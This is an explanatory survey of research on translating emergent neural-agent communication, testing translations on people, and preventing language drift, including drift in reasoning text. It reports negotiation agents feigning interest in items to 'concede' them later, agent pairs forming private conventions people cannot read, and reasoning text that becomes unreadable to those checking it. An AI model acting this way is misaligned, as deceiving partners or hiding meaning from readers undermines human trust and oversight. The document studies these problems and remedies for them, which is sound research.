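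A second model drops the assumption that messages have parts. Here the clues come from nonsense that neither language would express, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If a fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense of this kind, and the source language has T different texts, the error is at most on the order of

log |Θ| / (α · min(m, T))

where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family, so that log |Θ| is roughly the length of the description needed to pick one out. A translator has to be simple compared with the language it translates.

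This condition is hard to meet for protocols like those in the COCO games. The inter-category game produces about 200 different messages. If each corresponded to one of 200 captions, with no reusable parts, specifying the right match would take 1,245 bits. If a tenth of possible texts are nonsense, the formula's denominator is only 20, so it guarantees nothing. A regular code in which each of 64 symbols stands for one of 64 words takes only 296 bits to specify, and if it produced 20,000 different messages, the denominator would be 2,000. Real translators can also use how often each message occurs, which the two models omit by design, so the COCO results do not contradict the theory.

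The theory also requires the correct translation to be plausible under the prior. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that whales may communicate about things for which English has no words, and suggest that an ideal translator would then write "(something about echolocation)". The translators in the COCO study could not do this because their English data consisted of captions, and people rarely write captions like "brighter on the left than on the right". If a message meant that, the system would still have produced a sentence about a man, a giraffe or a laptop. The researchers suspect that agents in the category game relied on features such as angle, background and object size. If so, the translator would have had no suitable sentence for many of their messages.

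Plausible output does not show that a translator works. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a partial check that needs neither reference translations nor observations of the speakers. They translate a conversation turn by turn and test whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. A translator that invents each sentence separately should fail, since its sentences would follow from one another only by chance. In experiments on human languages with little available data, the test results correlated highly with scores based on reference translations. A referential game with one message per round has no order to test, so the check would suit agents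 that exchange several messages about the same task.

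## Testing translations on human readers

The most direct way to test a translation is to have a person use it to play the game. Scores such as BLEU and CLIP don't involve a human reader, and *Translating Neuralese* used "model humans" in place of people. People can rate how natural a message sounds, as they have done for English that drifted during training, but a natural sentence can still describe the wrong picture.

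### Putting a person in the receiver's place

A basic test has five steps:

1. Record the sender's messages for a set of targets, and fix the candidates for each target before anyone reads a message.
2. Show a person the candidates and the translated message.
3. Ask the person to pick the target, and don't reveal whether the choice was right.
4. Give each item to several people.
5. Repeat the test with shuffled translations, so that each set of candidates comes with a translation of some other message.

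For the protocols about COCO photographs, people would choose among the same ten candidates as the receiver. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and the receiver's success rate would show how well the original messages identify the right photograph.

The shuffled control is necessary because readers have preferences. Suppose they choose between two pictures and tend to pick faces when they can't interpret a word. If two thirds of the targets are faces, readers who always pick the face will score 67% without understanding anything. They would still score 67% with shuffled words, so the control would reveal the bias.

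Testing each item on several readers can distinguish a vague translation from a misleading one. If ten people split evenly between two pictures, the word probably gave them little information. If all ten choose the wrong picture, the word meant something to them, but not what the sender used it for. Because all ten may make the same association, their answers are not independent tests of the translation, so a good test also needs many items.

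Withholding the right answers matters because people who receive feedback can start to learn the code itself. Their ability to learn it is also worth testing, but it doesn't show whether the translation was clear to begin with.

### A sender that also learned to name pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a sender with a partly human vocabulary. They gave 100 symbols to the sender that compares the two images. At each training step, it was equally likely to play the game or to label an ImageNet photograph with one of 100 object names. Both tasks used the same layer to encode the images, which the researchers hoped would lead the sender to use each symbol for the object with the corresponding name.

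The agents still reached full success with the naming practice. The sender used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for the same design without naming, and purity rose from 41% to 70%. The paper reports the 70% as 37 points above chance. Even if 37 is the chance level rather than the margin, a mix-up that seems likely for some of the paper's other results, purity would still be 33 points above chance.

In 632 test pairs, the target was an object that had one of the 100 names. The sender sent the matching symbol 47% of the time, against 1% for a random choice. This is a large effect, but someone who read the symbols as their names would still have read the wrong name more than half the time. The paper does not report how close the wrong names were to the right ones, and "lion" for a tiger would be much less misleading than "lion" for a chair.

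The researchers then had agents play the game with pictures from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people have described particular regions. The sender was still trained to name ImageNet pictures, but it received no names for the new ones. The agents again had a perfect success rate, this time using all 100 symbols.

For each symbol, the researchers randomly chose three rounds that the agents had won, or two where only two were available, which gave 298 pairs of pictures. Online participants saw each pair with the symbol's name and chose the picture that seemed more related to the name. The researchers collected ten judgements per pair. People chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

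Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 68% score. Even if we counted all the judgements about each word as a single trial, leaving only 100 trials, 68% would be more than three standard errors above chance. The paper mentions no shuffled control, but one is less important than usual here because the researchers picked the target at random from the two pictures, so shuffled words should have scored close to 50%.

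The result is still modest. People would also score 68% if they understood the word in 36% of cases and guessed in the rest. The figure also does not show how many ordinary rounds a person would win, because every symbol contributed about three pairs regardless of how often the sender used it.

### What "dolphin" meant

People's own descriptions of the pictures included at least one of the 100 names in only 25 of the 298 pairs, so the sender rarely had a suitable word. It sent "dolphin" for a stretch of open sea, and all ten readers still chose the right picture. It sent "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten readers chose correctly.

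Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, in which a speaker refers to something by the name of a related thing, as when "the crown" means the monarch. They point out that such shifts of meaning are a core feature of human language.

The readers' agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They would have agreed just as strongly about which picture goes with "dolphin" if the sender had picked the word at random, and they would then have been right half the time. The "fence" result could even come from lucky guesses by the readers. If everyone guessed, about 16 of the 298 pairs would still get eight or more correct answers out of ten. The average of 68% is better evidence that the sender's choices had some connection with the words' meanings.

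But the connection need not be metonymy. A person who says "dolphin" to mean the sea knows the two are different and relies on the listener to link them. This sender had trained with a receiver that had no knowledge of dolphins and so could not make that link. A simpler explanation is that the sender had learned its symbol for dolphins from photographs that mostly also showed water, and any large area of blue was enough to trigger it. In that case "dolphin" never meant the animal alone, and the readers made the link from the animal to the sea themselves.

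A pair of images, one of open sea and one of a dolphin lying on a beach, would help separate the two explanations. A person would use "dolphin" for the animal. If the sender used it for the sea, "water" would be the better translation.

The two-picture test also misses a translation error. A reader who sees the sea next to, say, a building can work out what "dolphin" refers to, but someone who has only a log of messages would believe that the sender had seen a dolphin. Under the belief rule the translation is wrong, even though it led all ten people to the right action.

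### Drawings instead of words

A drawing can resemble its subject, so it might need no translation. Mihai and Hare (2021) tested this in *Learning to Draw* with a sender that saw a photograph and drew straight black lines on a white background. The receiver used the drawing to find the photograph among several candidates.

Some agents trained only to win. Others also had to keep the drawing similar to the photograph, as judged by a vision network trained on ImageNet's labels. This second objective, called a perceptual loss, is

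Σ_l (w_l / (H_l W_l)) · Σ_h,w ‖Ŝ − P̂‖²

Here Ŝ and P̂ are the network's normalised responses to the sketch and the photograph at position (h, w) in layer l, H_l and W_l are that layer's height and width, and w_l is its weight. Early layers respond to details such as edges, and later ones to larger structures. When the researchers used only one of the first two blocks of layers, the drawings were unrecognisable.

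Six people then took the receiver's place. Each saw 30 drawings from every kind of sender, with ten candidate photographs per drawing, and got no feedback. Another six played the same games but learned the right answer after each choice. In the last two rows of the table, each of the ten candidates showed a different kind of object.

| Training | Lines | Trained receiver | People: exact photograph | People: right kind of object | People with feedback: exact photograph |
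|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Game and resemblance | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 37.8% |
| Game and resemblance | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| Game and resemblance, all kinds different | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Game and resemblance, all kinds different | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 41.7% |

Random guessing would pick the exact photograph 10% of the time. When agents trained only to win, the receiver never failed in this test, but people did no better than guessing. Sending pictures was therefore not enough to make the messages readable to people. The resemblance objective greatly improved people's accuracy, though they still did far worse than the trained receiver.

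Mihai and Hare note that people recognised the kind of object more often than the exact photograph, even for the drawings from game-only training. Guessing alone would produce this difference. The photographs came from ten equally common classes, so in the first three rows a random guess has a 10% chance of picking the target and a 9% chance of picking another photograph of the same kind of object. Guessing would therefore get the kind right 19% of the time, and people scored below that with the game-only drawings.

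Someone who recognised only the kind of object in a drawing, then guessed among the candidates of that kind, would find the exact photograph about 65% of the time. With 20-line drawings, people who chose the right kind found the exact photograph 69% of the time, so they seem to have learned little from the drawings beyond the kind of object. With 50 lines, they found it 78% of the time, which suggests that the extra lines conveyed something about the particular photograph.

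The paper also reports that feedback significantly improved people's scores on the game-only drawings, with a p-value below 0.0001. But the percentages correspond to 15 and 25 correct choices out of 180, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. It remains unclear whether people can learn such a code, and the researchers say that 30 games may be too few. The study was a small pilot, and all the drawings of each kind came from a single training run.

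Another of their experiments shows that a message can look like something without meaning it. The researchers replaced the resemblance objective with one that pushed every drawing towards the same picture of a dog. The agents still communicated about photographs of faces by varying the dog.

More recent work on drawing has focused on whether agents understand each other. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained separate populations of sketching agents and then paired senders with receivers from other populations. With handwritten digits and ten candidates, success between strangers rose from 23% for populations of one to 90% for populations of 256. With small colour photographs, it rose from 16% to 46% for populations of 64.

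Kim did not test people. The study compares the agents' drawings with reference sketches that a network made purely to resemble the photographs, and drawings closer to these references worked better with unfamiliar agents. But a network measured that resemblance, and Kim says that the agents' drawings remain highly abstract to human observers. Drawings that unfamiliar agents can read may therefore still be unreadable to people. *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering* (2023) evaluates human interpretability separately from success at answering questions and the complexity of the drawings.

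### People who learned a code that networks invented

Researchers can ask people to learn an emergent protocol instead of translating it. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) made this easier by using symbols that are points on a plane. Two of these symbols can be close together or far apart, whereas ordinary discrete symbols are all equally different from each other.

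Their agents developed ten symbols for ten kinds of object. Participants saw eight of the points with English labels, then a ninth without one. They had to choose which of two pictures the ninth point referred to. One picture showed an animal and the other a vehicle, and neither belonged to a labelled kind. Participants were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the points came from a language model's representations of the English names, people scored 66%, which was not significantly different.

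Participants could succeed just by noticing whether the new point lay among the animals or the vehicles. The researchers had also built this division into the reward, which penalized confusing an animal with a vehicle more than confusing two animals. The experiment shows that people can use the layout of a network's code to interpret a new symbol, but not that the agents would have separated animals from vehicles on their own.

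Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, had people learn a complete set of symbols by using them. In their game, a lost child knows where it is on a grid and sends one symbol to a parent, who has to find the child within 20 steps. Two networks had first learned the game together, without any human data. They used nine symbols, each for a different patch of the grid, and symbols with similar vectors tended to refer to nearby patches.

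A person then replaced one of the networks, playing 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent. The symbols appeared on the screen as numbered points, and nobody told the participants what they meant. For half of the participants, the positions of the points reflected the distances between the networks' symbols. The other half used ordinary symbols with no such distances, which the researchers assigned at random to the same arrangement of points. This is a well-designed control because both groups saw the same pattern, but only one could use it to work out meanings.

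The results cover 76 people, after the researchers excluded 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Teams with the meaningful layout needed 12.7 steps on average, and the others needed 13.6. The advantage came mainly from rounds in which the person was the child (13.1 steps against 14.5). When the person was the parent, there was no significant difference. One possible reason is that when neighbouring symbols mean neighbouring places, a child who picks a neighbouring symbol by mistake still sends the parent to roughly the right area.

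People can therefore learn to use a code that networks developed on their own, at least when it has nine symbols and a helpful layout. The comparison does not show how much people learned in total, because both groups' symbols indicated the child's location. A third group with meaningless symbols would have shown how many steps the messages saved.

In a second experiment, about cars at a junction, Karten and colleagues translated the symbols before people saw them. Each message became a set of warning triangles on the map, which showed the probability that another car was in each square. This is close to belief matching without words. A symbol that could refer to several places didn't have to become a single phrase, so people could see the uncertainty.

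### When a person helps to shape the code

People can memorise nine symbols, but the agents in the COCO games used hundreds of different messages. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, argue that memory is one of the main reasons human and network languages differ. People cannot remember a separate label for everything, so they reuse parts of labels in regular ways. A large network can memorise an irregular code, so it has less need to reuse parts. People also take turns speaking and listening, whereas in most of these experiments one network only sends and the other only receives.

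Researchers can push networks towards codes with reusable parts. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that periodically resetting the agents, so that new learners have to pick up the code, does this and also makes the code easier for other networks to learn. Another approach is to include a person from the start.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had 45 people play a referential game with four candidates. Thirty of them played in pairs with each other, and 15 played with Llama 3 70B, a language model. The researchers also had results from pairs of language models. Every pair started with the same kind of artificial language, in which random labels such as "pikuku" stood for pictures that differed in shape, colour and number. The participants studied 15 labels and then used them in the game, taking turns as sender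 and receiver. They could change the labels as they played.

The people found the labels hard to learn. After two rounds of study, they matched labels with pictures correctly 47% of the time and reproduced only 10% of the labels exactly. The model scored 97% and 45%, but it had the whole vocabulary in its prompt, including the item being tested.

Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round of the game to 80% in the fourth. They quickly replaced most of the original labels and kept only fragments. Some showed number by repetition, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Mixed pairs, in which a person played with the model, succeeded 66% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but finished below the other two kinds of pair. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed the researchers' claim that their partner was human.

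Pairs of models tended to reuse the same label for different pictures, and only 62% of their labels were distinct, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The model pairs' labels were also longer and had a more fixed order. On most of these measures, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. But if the averages include both partners' labels, some of the shift is automatic, because half of a mixed pair's labels came from a person. The model's labels alone would be better evidence that it had adapted.

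Mixed pairs' labels were more human-like but less regular. They scored lower than those of model pairs on topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings have similar labels. In every kind of pair, higher scores were associated with more success.

The researchers made up the original labels, and the model had already learned from human text, so this experiment does not test whether people can read an emergent protocol. Starting from a code that two networks had developed on their own would be a harder test, because the human partner might have to learn new categories as well as new labels.

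## Keeping English from drifting when agents train on each other

Researchers can avoid having to translate an invented code if they start with agents that already know a human language and the agents keep to ordinary English. Each agent first learns from human-written text, such as captions or dialogues. The agents then practise a task together (self-play), and reinforcement learning adjusts them to succeed at it more often.

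Agents that begin with human language often lose its ordinary form or meaning when they train further for reward. This is called language drift. A drifted message can mislead people more than one in an invented language, because readers will take its English words in their usual sense.

### Why reward does not protect meaning

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game with two buttons. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, who then pushes a button. The pair wins if the executor pushes red for a triangle and blue for a square. They still win every round if the instructor sends "push blue" for triangles and "push red" for squares, as long as the executor has learned to push the button that the message doesn't name. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so swapping the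 two words doesn't lower it.

Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor uses the words correctly, and θ_E the probability that the executor follows them correctly. The chance of winning is

θ_I · θ_E + (1 − θ_I) · (1 − θ_E)

because two mistakes cancel out. It is 1 when both agents are always right, and also when both are always wrong. Training pushes θ_I up if θ_E is above ½ and down if it is below, and the same holds the other way round. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with the swapped meanings whenever θ_I + θ_E is less than 1 at the start. An executor that follows instructions correctly 80% of the time will therefore unlearn them if its instructor starts at 10%.

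In this model, two agents that both start with mostly correct English would not swap the words, because a gradual swap would take them through a stage of using the words at random and winning only half their rounds. The model therefore shows that swapped meanings earn the same reward as ordinary ones, but not why competent agents would lose the ordinary ones. A larger vocabulary probably makes drift easier. For example, a word that rarely comes up in the task can change meaning without any loss of reward.

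### Form, meaning and use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In its referential game, a speaker first learned to write English captions for cartoon scenes, then trained for reward with a listener that had to tell the target scene from one distractor.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. For example, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured this drift by calculating the log probability of each message under a language model that was not given the picture.

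Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as when a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. To measure it, the researchers scored messages with a language model that was given the target, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing would score badly. They also counted the words and three-word sequences that a message shared with human captions of the same picture.

In pragmatic drift, a message may be fluent and true, but the trained listener interprets it differently than a person would. One estimate of this drift is the trained listener's success in the game minus people's success.

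The table gives results for pairs of similar scenes. Both log probabilities are totals for a whole message, so long messages tend to score lower.

| Speaker | Fluency (log probability) | Fit to picture (log probability) | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no reward | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training | −442.0 | −279.6 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training with KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |
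| Reward plus captioning practice, low weight | −18.1 | −19.7 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward plus captioning practice, equal weight | −10.7 | −10.6 | 90% | 69% |
| Reward trains only the choice among 20 captions | −10.2 | −8.8 | 92% | 81% |
| Same, choosing with a model of the listener | −10.0 | −8.6 | 83% | 86% |
| No English at all | – | – | 98% | 50% |

Before any reward training, people found the target 78% of the time. All four speakers whose captioning network changed in response to reward did 7 to 16 points worse than this with people, although they did better with their own listeners. Each figure for people is based on 400 judgements, so gaps of two or three points could be luck, but these gaps are larger.

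Measuring only the form of the messages would have missed much of the problem. The speaker that gave captioning practice equal weight wrote messages almost as probable as the original captions, but people understood them only 69% of the time, compared with 90% for its listener.

The speakers that did best with people used a frozen captioning network. The network wrote 20 candidate captions for the target, and only a separate part that chose among them learned from reward. This keeps the sentences close to English, but the speaker has to write 20 captions for every one it sends, and it can't send anything the captioning network wouldn't have written.

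Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds. They had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. When reward training changed only how the speaker chose captions, the agent listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When it also changed both agents' vision networks, the agent listener's success rate rose to 96% and the human listeners' rate fell to 88%.

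In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which one it meant, but the listener chose correctly. The agents had formed a private convention, perhaps that the sentence referred to a yellow hat or to the darker picture. Such conventions can also form in text that a model writes to describe activations. The fall from 92% to 88% is only about two standard errors if these percentages also come from 400 judgements each. The listener's improvement is firmer evidence that the agents were using the sentences to convey more than their English meaning.

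The subtraction can also miss private conventions. In the first version of this test, people scored 4 points higher than the agent listener, presumably because they understand English better. A listener could make up for its poorer English with a private convention and score the same as people, and the measure would then show no drift.

### The negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. The two valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. Agents first learned to imitate these dialogues, then trained to score more points.

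In the paper, the messages diverged from human language when the researchers updated both agents, so they updated only one, which practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. After every four updates for reward, they also gave it one update on the human dialogues. News stories that year claimed that Facebook had shut its chatbots down because they had invented a secret language, but the paper describes an ordinary change to the training method.

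The drifted messages had been a nuisance because the agents were meant to negotiate with people. When they later did so in English, few of the people seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine. The agents' most striking behaviour, which was in readable English, was to feign interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" them.

Language quality fell only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly an agent predicts what people write, rose from 5.5 for the imitation model to 5.9 after reward training. Lewis and colleagues say the rise may partly reflect different decisions about what to offer, rather than worse English.

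Holding the partner fixed protects the language, but the agent then learns to exploit that partner's weaknesses. The agent trained for reward averaged 7.1 points to the fixed partner's 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3 to their 5.0, below the imitation model's 4.7. The share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal also fell, from 77% with the imitation model to 67%, because people were more willing than the simulated partner to walk away from a stubborn opponent.

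### A translation game with English in the middle

Drift is easier to measure precisely when we know what each message should have been. For this purpose, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used two translation networks. The first translated a French caption into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. They then trained together on captions of photographs, and the first network's reward depended on how probable the correct German caption was, given its English message. The researchers used English captions of the same photographs only for scoring.

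They tried adding two further terms to the first agent's reward, separately and together:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ · log p(English) + β₂ · log p(image | English)

The second term comes from a language model and favours probable English sentences. The third, called grounding, comes from a network that matches captions with images and favours English that fits the photograph. Since drifting messages tended to grow very long, the researchers also limited the English to the length of the French.

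| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Plus language model (encyclopedia text) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus language model (encyclopedia text) and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Plus language model (photo captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
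| Plus language model (photo captions) and grounding | 26.2 | 27.9 |

When training rewarded only the German, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating "table". The German still correctly described an older man looking at the table, though with a shirt instead of a jacket.

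One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the English caption contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this use while playing. Presumably "punk" could take on a new meaning because it is so rare in captions.

The language model restored fluency but not necessarily meaning. With it, the share of articles and similar words that the first agent reproduced correctly rose from 57% to 72%, but the share of nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and that of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The agent also began to add quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text. Adding grounding as well raised the shares to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and the researchers saw no more cases like "punk".

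Grounding added between 1.1 and 2.0 points to the English score, depending on the language model's training text. The gains are about as large as the typical variation between training runs, and each figure is the average of only three runs. But the score improved with all four language models tested, so the effect is probably real. Grounding alone did little for the English score, and it requires an image for every sentence, which rules it out for most dialogue.

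In this game, keeping the English readable also improved the German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrow the range of codes the agents have to search through. The second agent already understood English, so it would also have learned more easily from a first agent that stuck to English.

### Penalties and practice on human text

A KL penalty needs no images. Training subtracts a charge for moving away from the original model:

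reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π gives the current model's probabilities for each message and π₀ the original model's. In the two-button game, suppose the original instructor sent "push red" for a triangle 95% of the time. Always sending "push red" then has a divergence of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, while always sending "push blue" has one of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the swap reduces a reward of 1 by 0.3, so the swap no longer scores as well as ordinary English.

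But the penalty also applies to useful changes, such as choosing an unusual caption because the usual one fits both pictures. It also has little effect on a message like "Mike has a hat", which is already a probable caption. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the penalty eliminated most of the structural drift but raised people's success rate only from 62% to 69%, below the 78% they achieved before reward training.

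Another remedy is to keep returning to human examples. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared several training schedules in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. In the basic one, the agents learn from human messages until they stop improving, then alternate between a block of self-play and a block of practice on the same messages. The researchers judged each schedule by how well the listener understood a speaker of the target language, which was English in a game with photographs and an artificial code in a simpler game.

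Performance in the target language usually fell after a block of self-play, then rose above its previous level after the next block of human examples. In the photograph game, agents that learned from human examples and then switched permanently to self-play did much worse than those that alternated between the two. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, but the differences between the alternating schedules were small.

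Starting with self-play and teaching the human language afterwards was less efficient than the reverse order. In a small test with ten words, agents first invented a code that worked, and the researchers then taught them the correct meanings of a few words. The agents corrected those words but left the rest of their code unchanged, so two words could end up with the same meaning. When the human examples came first, self-play filled in the missing words sensibly. This counts against developing a code from scratch as a first step towards English, though it does not show that such a code is hard to translate.

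Lowe and colleagues also trained 50 pairs of agents separately and then trained a single agent to imitate them all. It understood English better than an agent from a single pair, presumably because each pair has different peculiarities, which tend to average out. The drawback is having to train 50 pairs. Alternation also requires human examples throughout, and works less well if they are few or come from a different kind of text.

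### Learning from a briefly trained copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, developed a remedy that needs human text only at the start:

1. Begin with a sender and receiver that have learned from human text. These are the students.
2. Copy them to make teachers, and train the teachers together for reward for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many inputs.
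4. Train the student sender to imitate these messages, again for a limited time.
5. Train the student receiver to understand the student sender, without changing the sender.
6. Make new teachers from the improved students and repeat.

The limit in step 2 matters because a teacher that trains for too long will drift too. The limit in step 4 is meant to let the student learn the regular patterns in the teacher's messages but not the oddities. In a small game with an artificial language, however, much longer imitation did harm only when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities for every word instead of the messages the teacher chose. When the researchers applied the method to English, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to its teacher's in most rounds.

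Lu and colleagues tested the method on the French-English-German game. Their starting agents and training method differed from those of Lee and colleagues, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing together | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Sender frozen | 29.4 | 21.0 |
| Reward only | 19.2 | 27.0 |
| Seeded iterated learning | About 29 | 28.3 |

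Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its original level and gave the best German score of the four. A comparison method mixed practice on human text into every training step. With a low weight on the human text, German did nearly as well, but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift, and English scored up to 1.2 points higher than with seeded iterated learning, but German scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

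Seeded iterated learning does not permanently protect the agents from drift. When the researchers switched partway through to ordinary reward training, the English score dropped sharply. The method also did not improve meaning. A separate network's success at finding the right photograph from the English message stayed constant, and rare words still caused problems. If the starting model consistently misuses a word, its students will probably learn to do the same.

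### More tasks, and periodic resets

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) points out that human languages also change as speakers adapt to one another. But word meanings are fairly stable, and Jacob and colleagues note that larger populations and frequent use help keep words from disappearing. They tried to reproduce this stabilizing effect by having one executor work with several instructors, each playing a different game.

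In the two-button example, the second game reverses the rule, so triangles call for blue and squares for red. If both instructors start with the same habits, any habit that pushes the executor towards the swap in one game pushes it equally hard away from the swap in the other, so the pushes cancel out at first. Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to the executor, which already follows instructions correctly more often than not. The instructors therefore learn to use the words correctly, which then improves the executor. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts above ½ never drifts in this setting, however badly the instructors begin.

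They also tested the idea on a strategy game in which the instructor picks one of 500 common English orders, such as "attack with dragon", and the executor controls an army. The orders never change, so only their meanings can drift, and some did. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in this game, so an executor wins more often, and earns more reward, if it builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen.

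An executor trained on three versions of the rules built the wrong unit less often than one trained on a single version. The researchers added up the executor's probabilities of building the wrong unit across all the types it could be told to build, and the total fell from 2.98 to 1.98. The game has at least six types, so the average error rate fell from at most about a half to at most about a third, which is still high.

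Training on more versions of the game did not generally hurt performance. Under the original rules, agents won 30% of games after imitating people, 66% after reward training on those rules alone, and 77% after training on three versions. To test for drift, the researchers also paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. With that instructor, the executor trained on one version won 48% of games, and the executor trained on three won 61%.

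However, the three-version executor had played three times as many games in total. When the single-version executor played that many, it won 59%, which closed most of the gap. When both had played the same number of games, the three-version executor led by 2 to 4 points in tests with three other unfamiliar instructors. Training with three versions therefore helps an executor work with new partners, but only slightly. These win rates depend on how well an executor plays as well as on whether it understands English.

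Periodic resets are simpler to arrange. During reward training, the system keeps a running average of the model's weights, which changes more slowly than the model itself. From time to time, it replaces the current model with this average and resets the average to the model from before reward training. Each reset undoes some drift and some progress on the task, but the model recovers its performance quickly. In tests on a small translation game, a film-review task and a technical question-answering chatbot, resets gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of training steps. The method needs no further human examples, but it does need storage for two extra copies of the model, which matters more as models grow.

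### Reasoning text after reinforcement learning

Language models now often write out their reasoning before answering, and people read this text to check what a model is doing. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and the reward depends only on whether it is right.

When a network is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, the same network writes the reasoning and uses it, so there is no second agent to freeze or replace as there is in self-play. The reward still does not depend on how the text reads, and a word can change its meaning as long as the network keeps using it consistently.

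Evidence that such text can become hard to read has accumulated since 2025. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) review several findings, including that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model developed in China, wrote hard-to-read text that switched between English and Chinese. Its developers found that penalising language mixing improved readability but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller add that bilingual people also switch languages, so this may not count as drift under the paper's definition.

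A 2025 study by Jose found that leading models sometimes produce unreadable passages in otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably harms performance. This suggests that the models use them, but the gap left by removing them may itself cause errors, as with blanking an agent's message. Replacing them with unreadable passages from other problems would be a better test.

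In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller found that when a task required a skill the original model lacked, there was more drift after reinforcement learning than after training on worked examples. One small model, trained on school maths problems, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Identical models trained on the same problems drifted in different ways, so even they might not be able to read each other's reasoning.

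Sullivan and Koller also prove that reinforcement learning of this kind permits unlimited drift, while training on a fixed set of examples does not. They prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and conclude that it may not be possible to keep reasoning readable at the frontier without hurting performance.

The proofs support a weaker conclusion than this because of how they define drift. It is the average, over prompts x, of

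KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

where P gives the probabilities of everything people might write in response, including both reasoning and answer, and π gives the model's. This becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people sometimes write, even if everything it does write is clear. Suppose people get a certain sum right 99% of the time. A model that explains the sum in the same words but makes ever fewer mistakes will drift without limit by this definition.

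Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reasons like a person but answers correctly must be using the words differently. This holds for a model that copies people's mistaken reasoning, but a model could instead write a correct argument that few people would have thought of, in English that anyone could follow. They also leave open how much reward a model would lose in practice under a given limit on drift. Lee and colleagues' translation game shows that a constraint on language can even help when training is limited.

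Models may also depart from English without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* by Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), vision-language models played a referential game with ten candidates, using only written instructions. When GPT-4o had to describe a picture of simple shapes in one word, it invented 64% of its words, including "Varok". For photographs, it invented words that were easier to understand, such as "Surfdog".

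The researchers then asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language. On pictures of flags, with messages of about ten characters, accuracy was 89%, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length. A receiver that did not know about the invented language was 10 to 15 points less accurate on flags and 30 to 40 points less accurate on the simple shapes.

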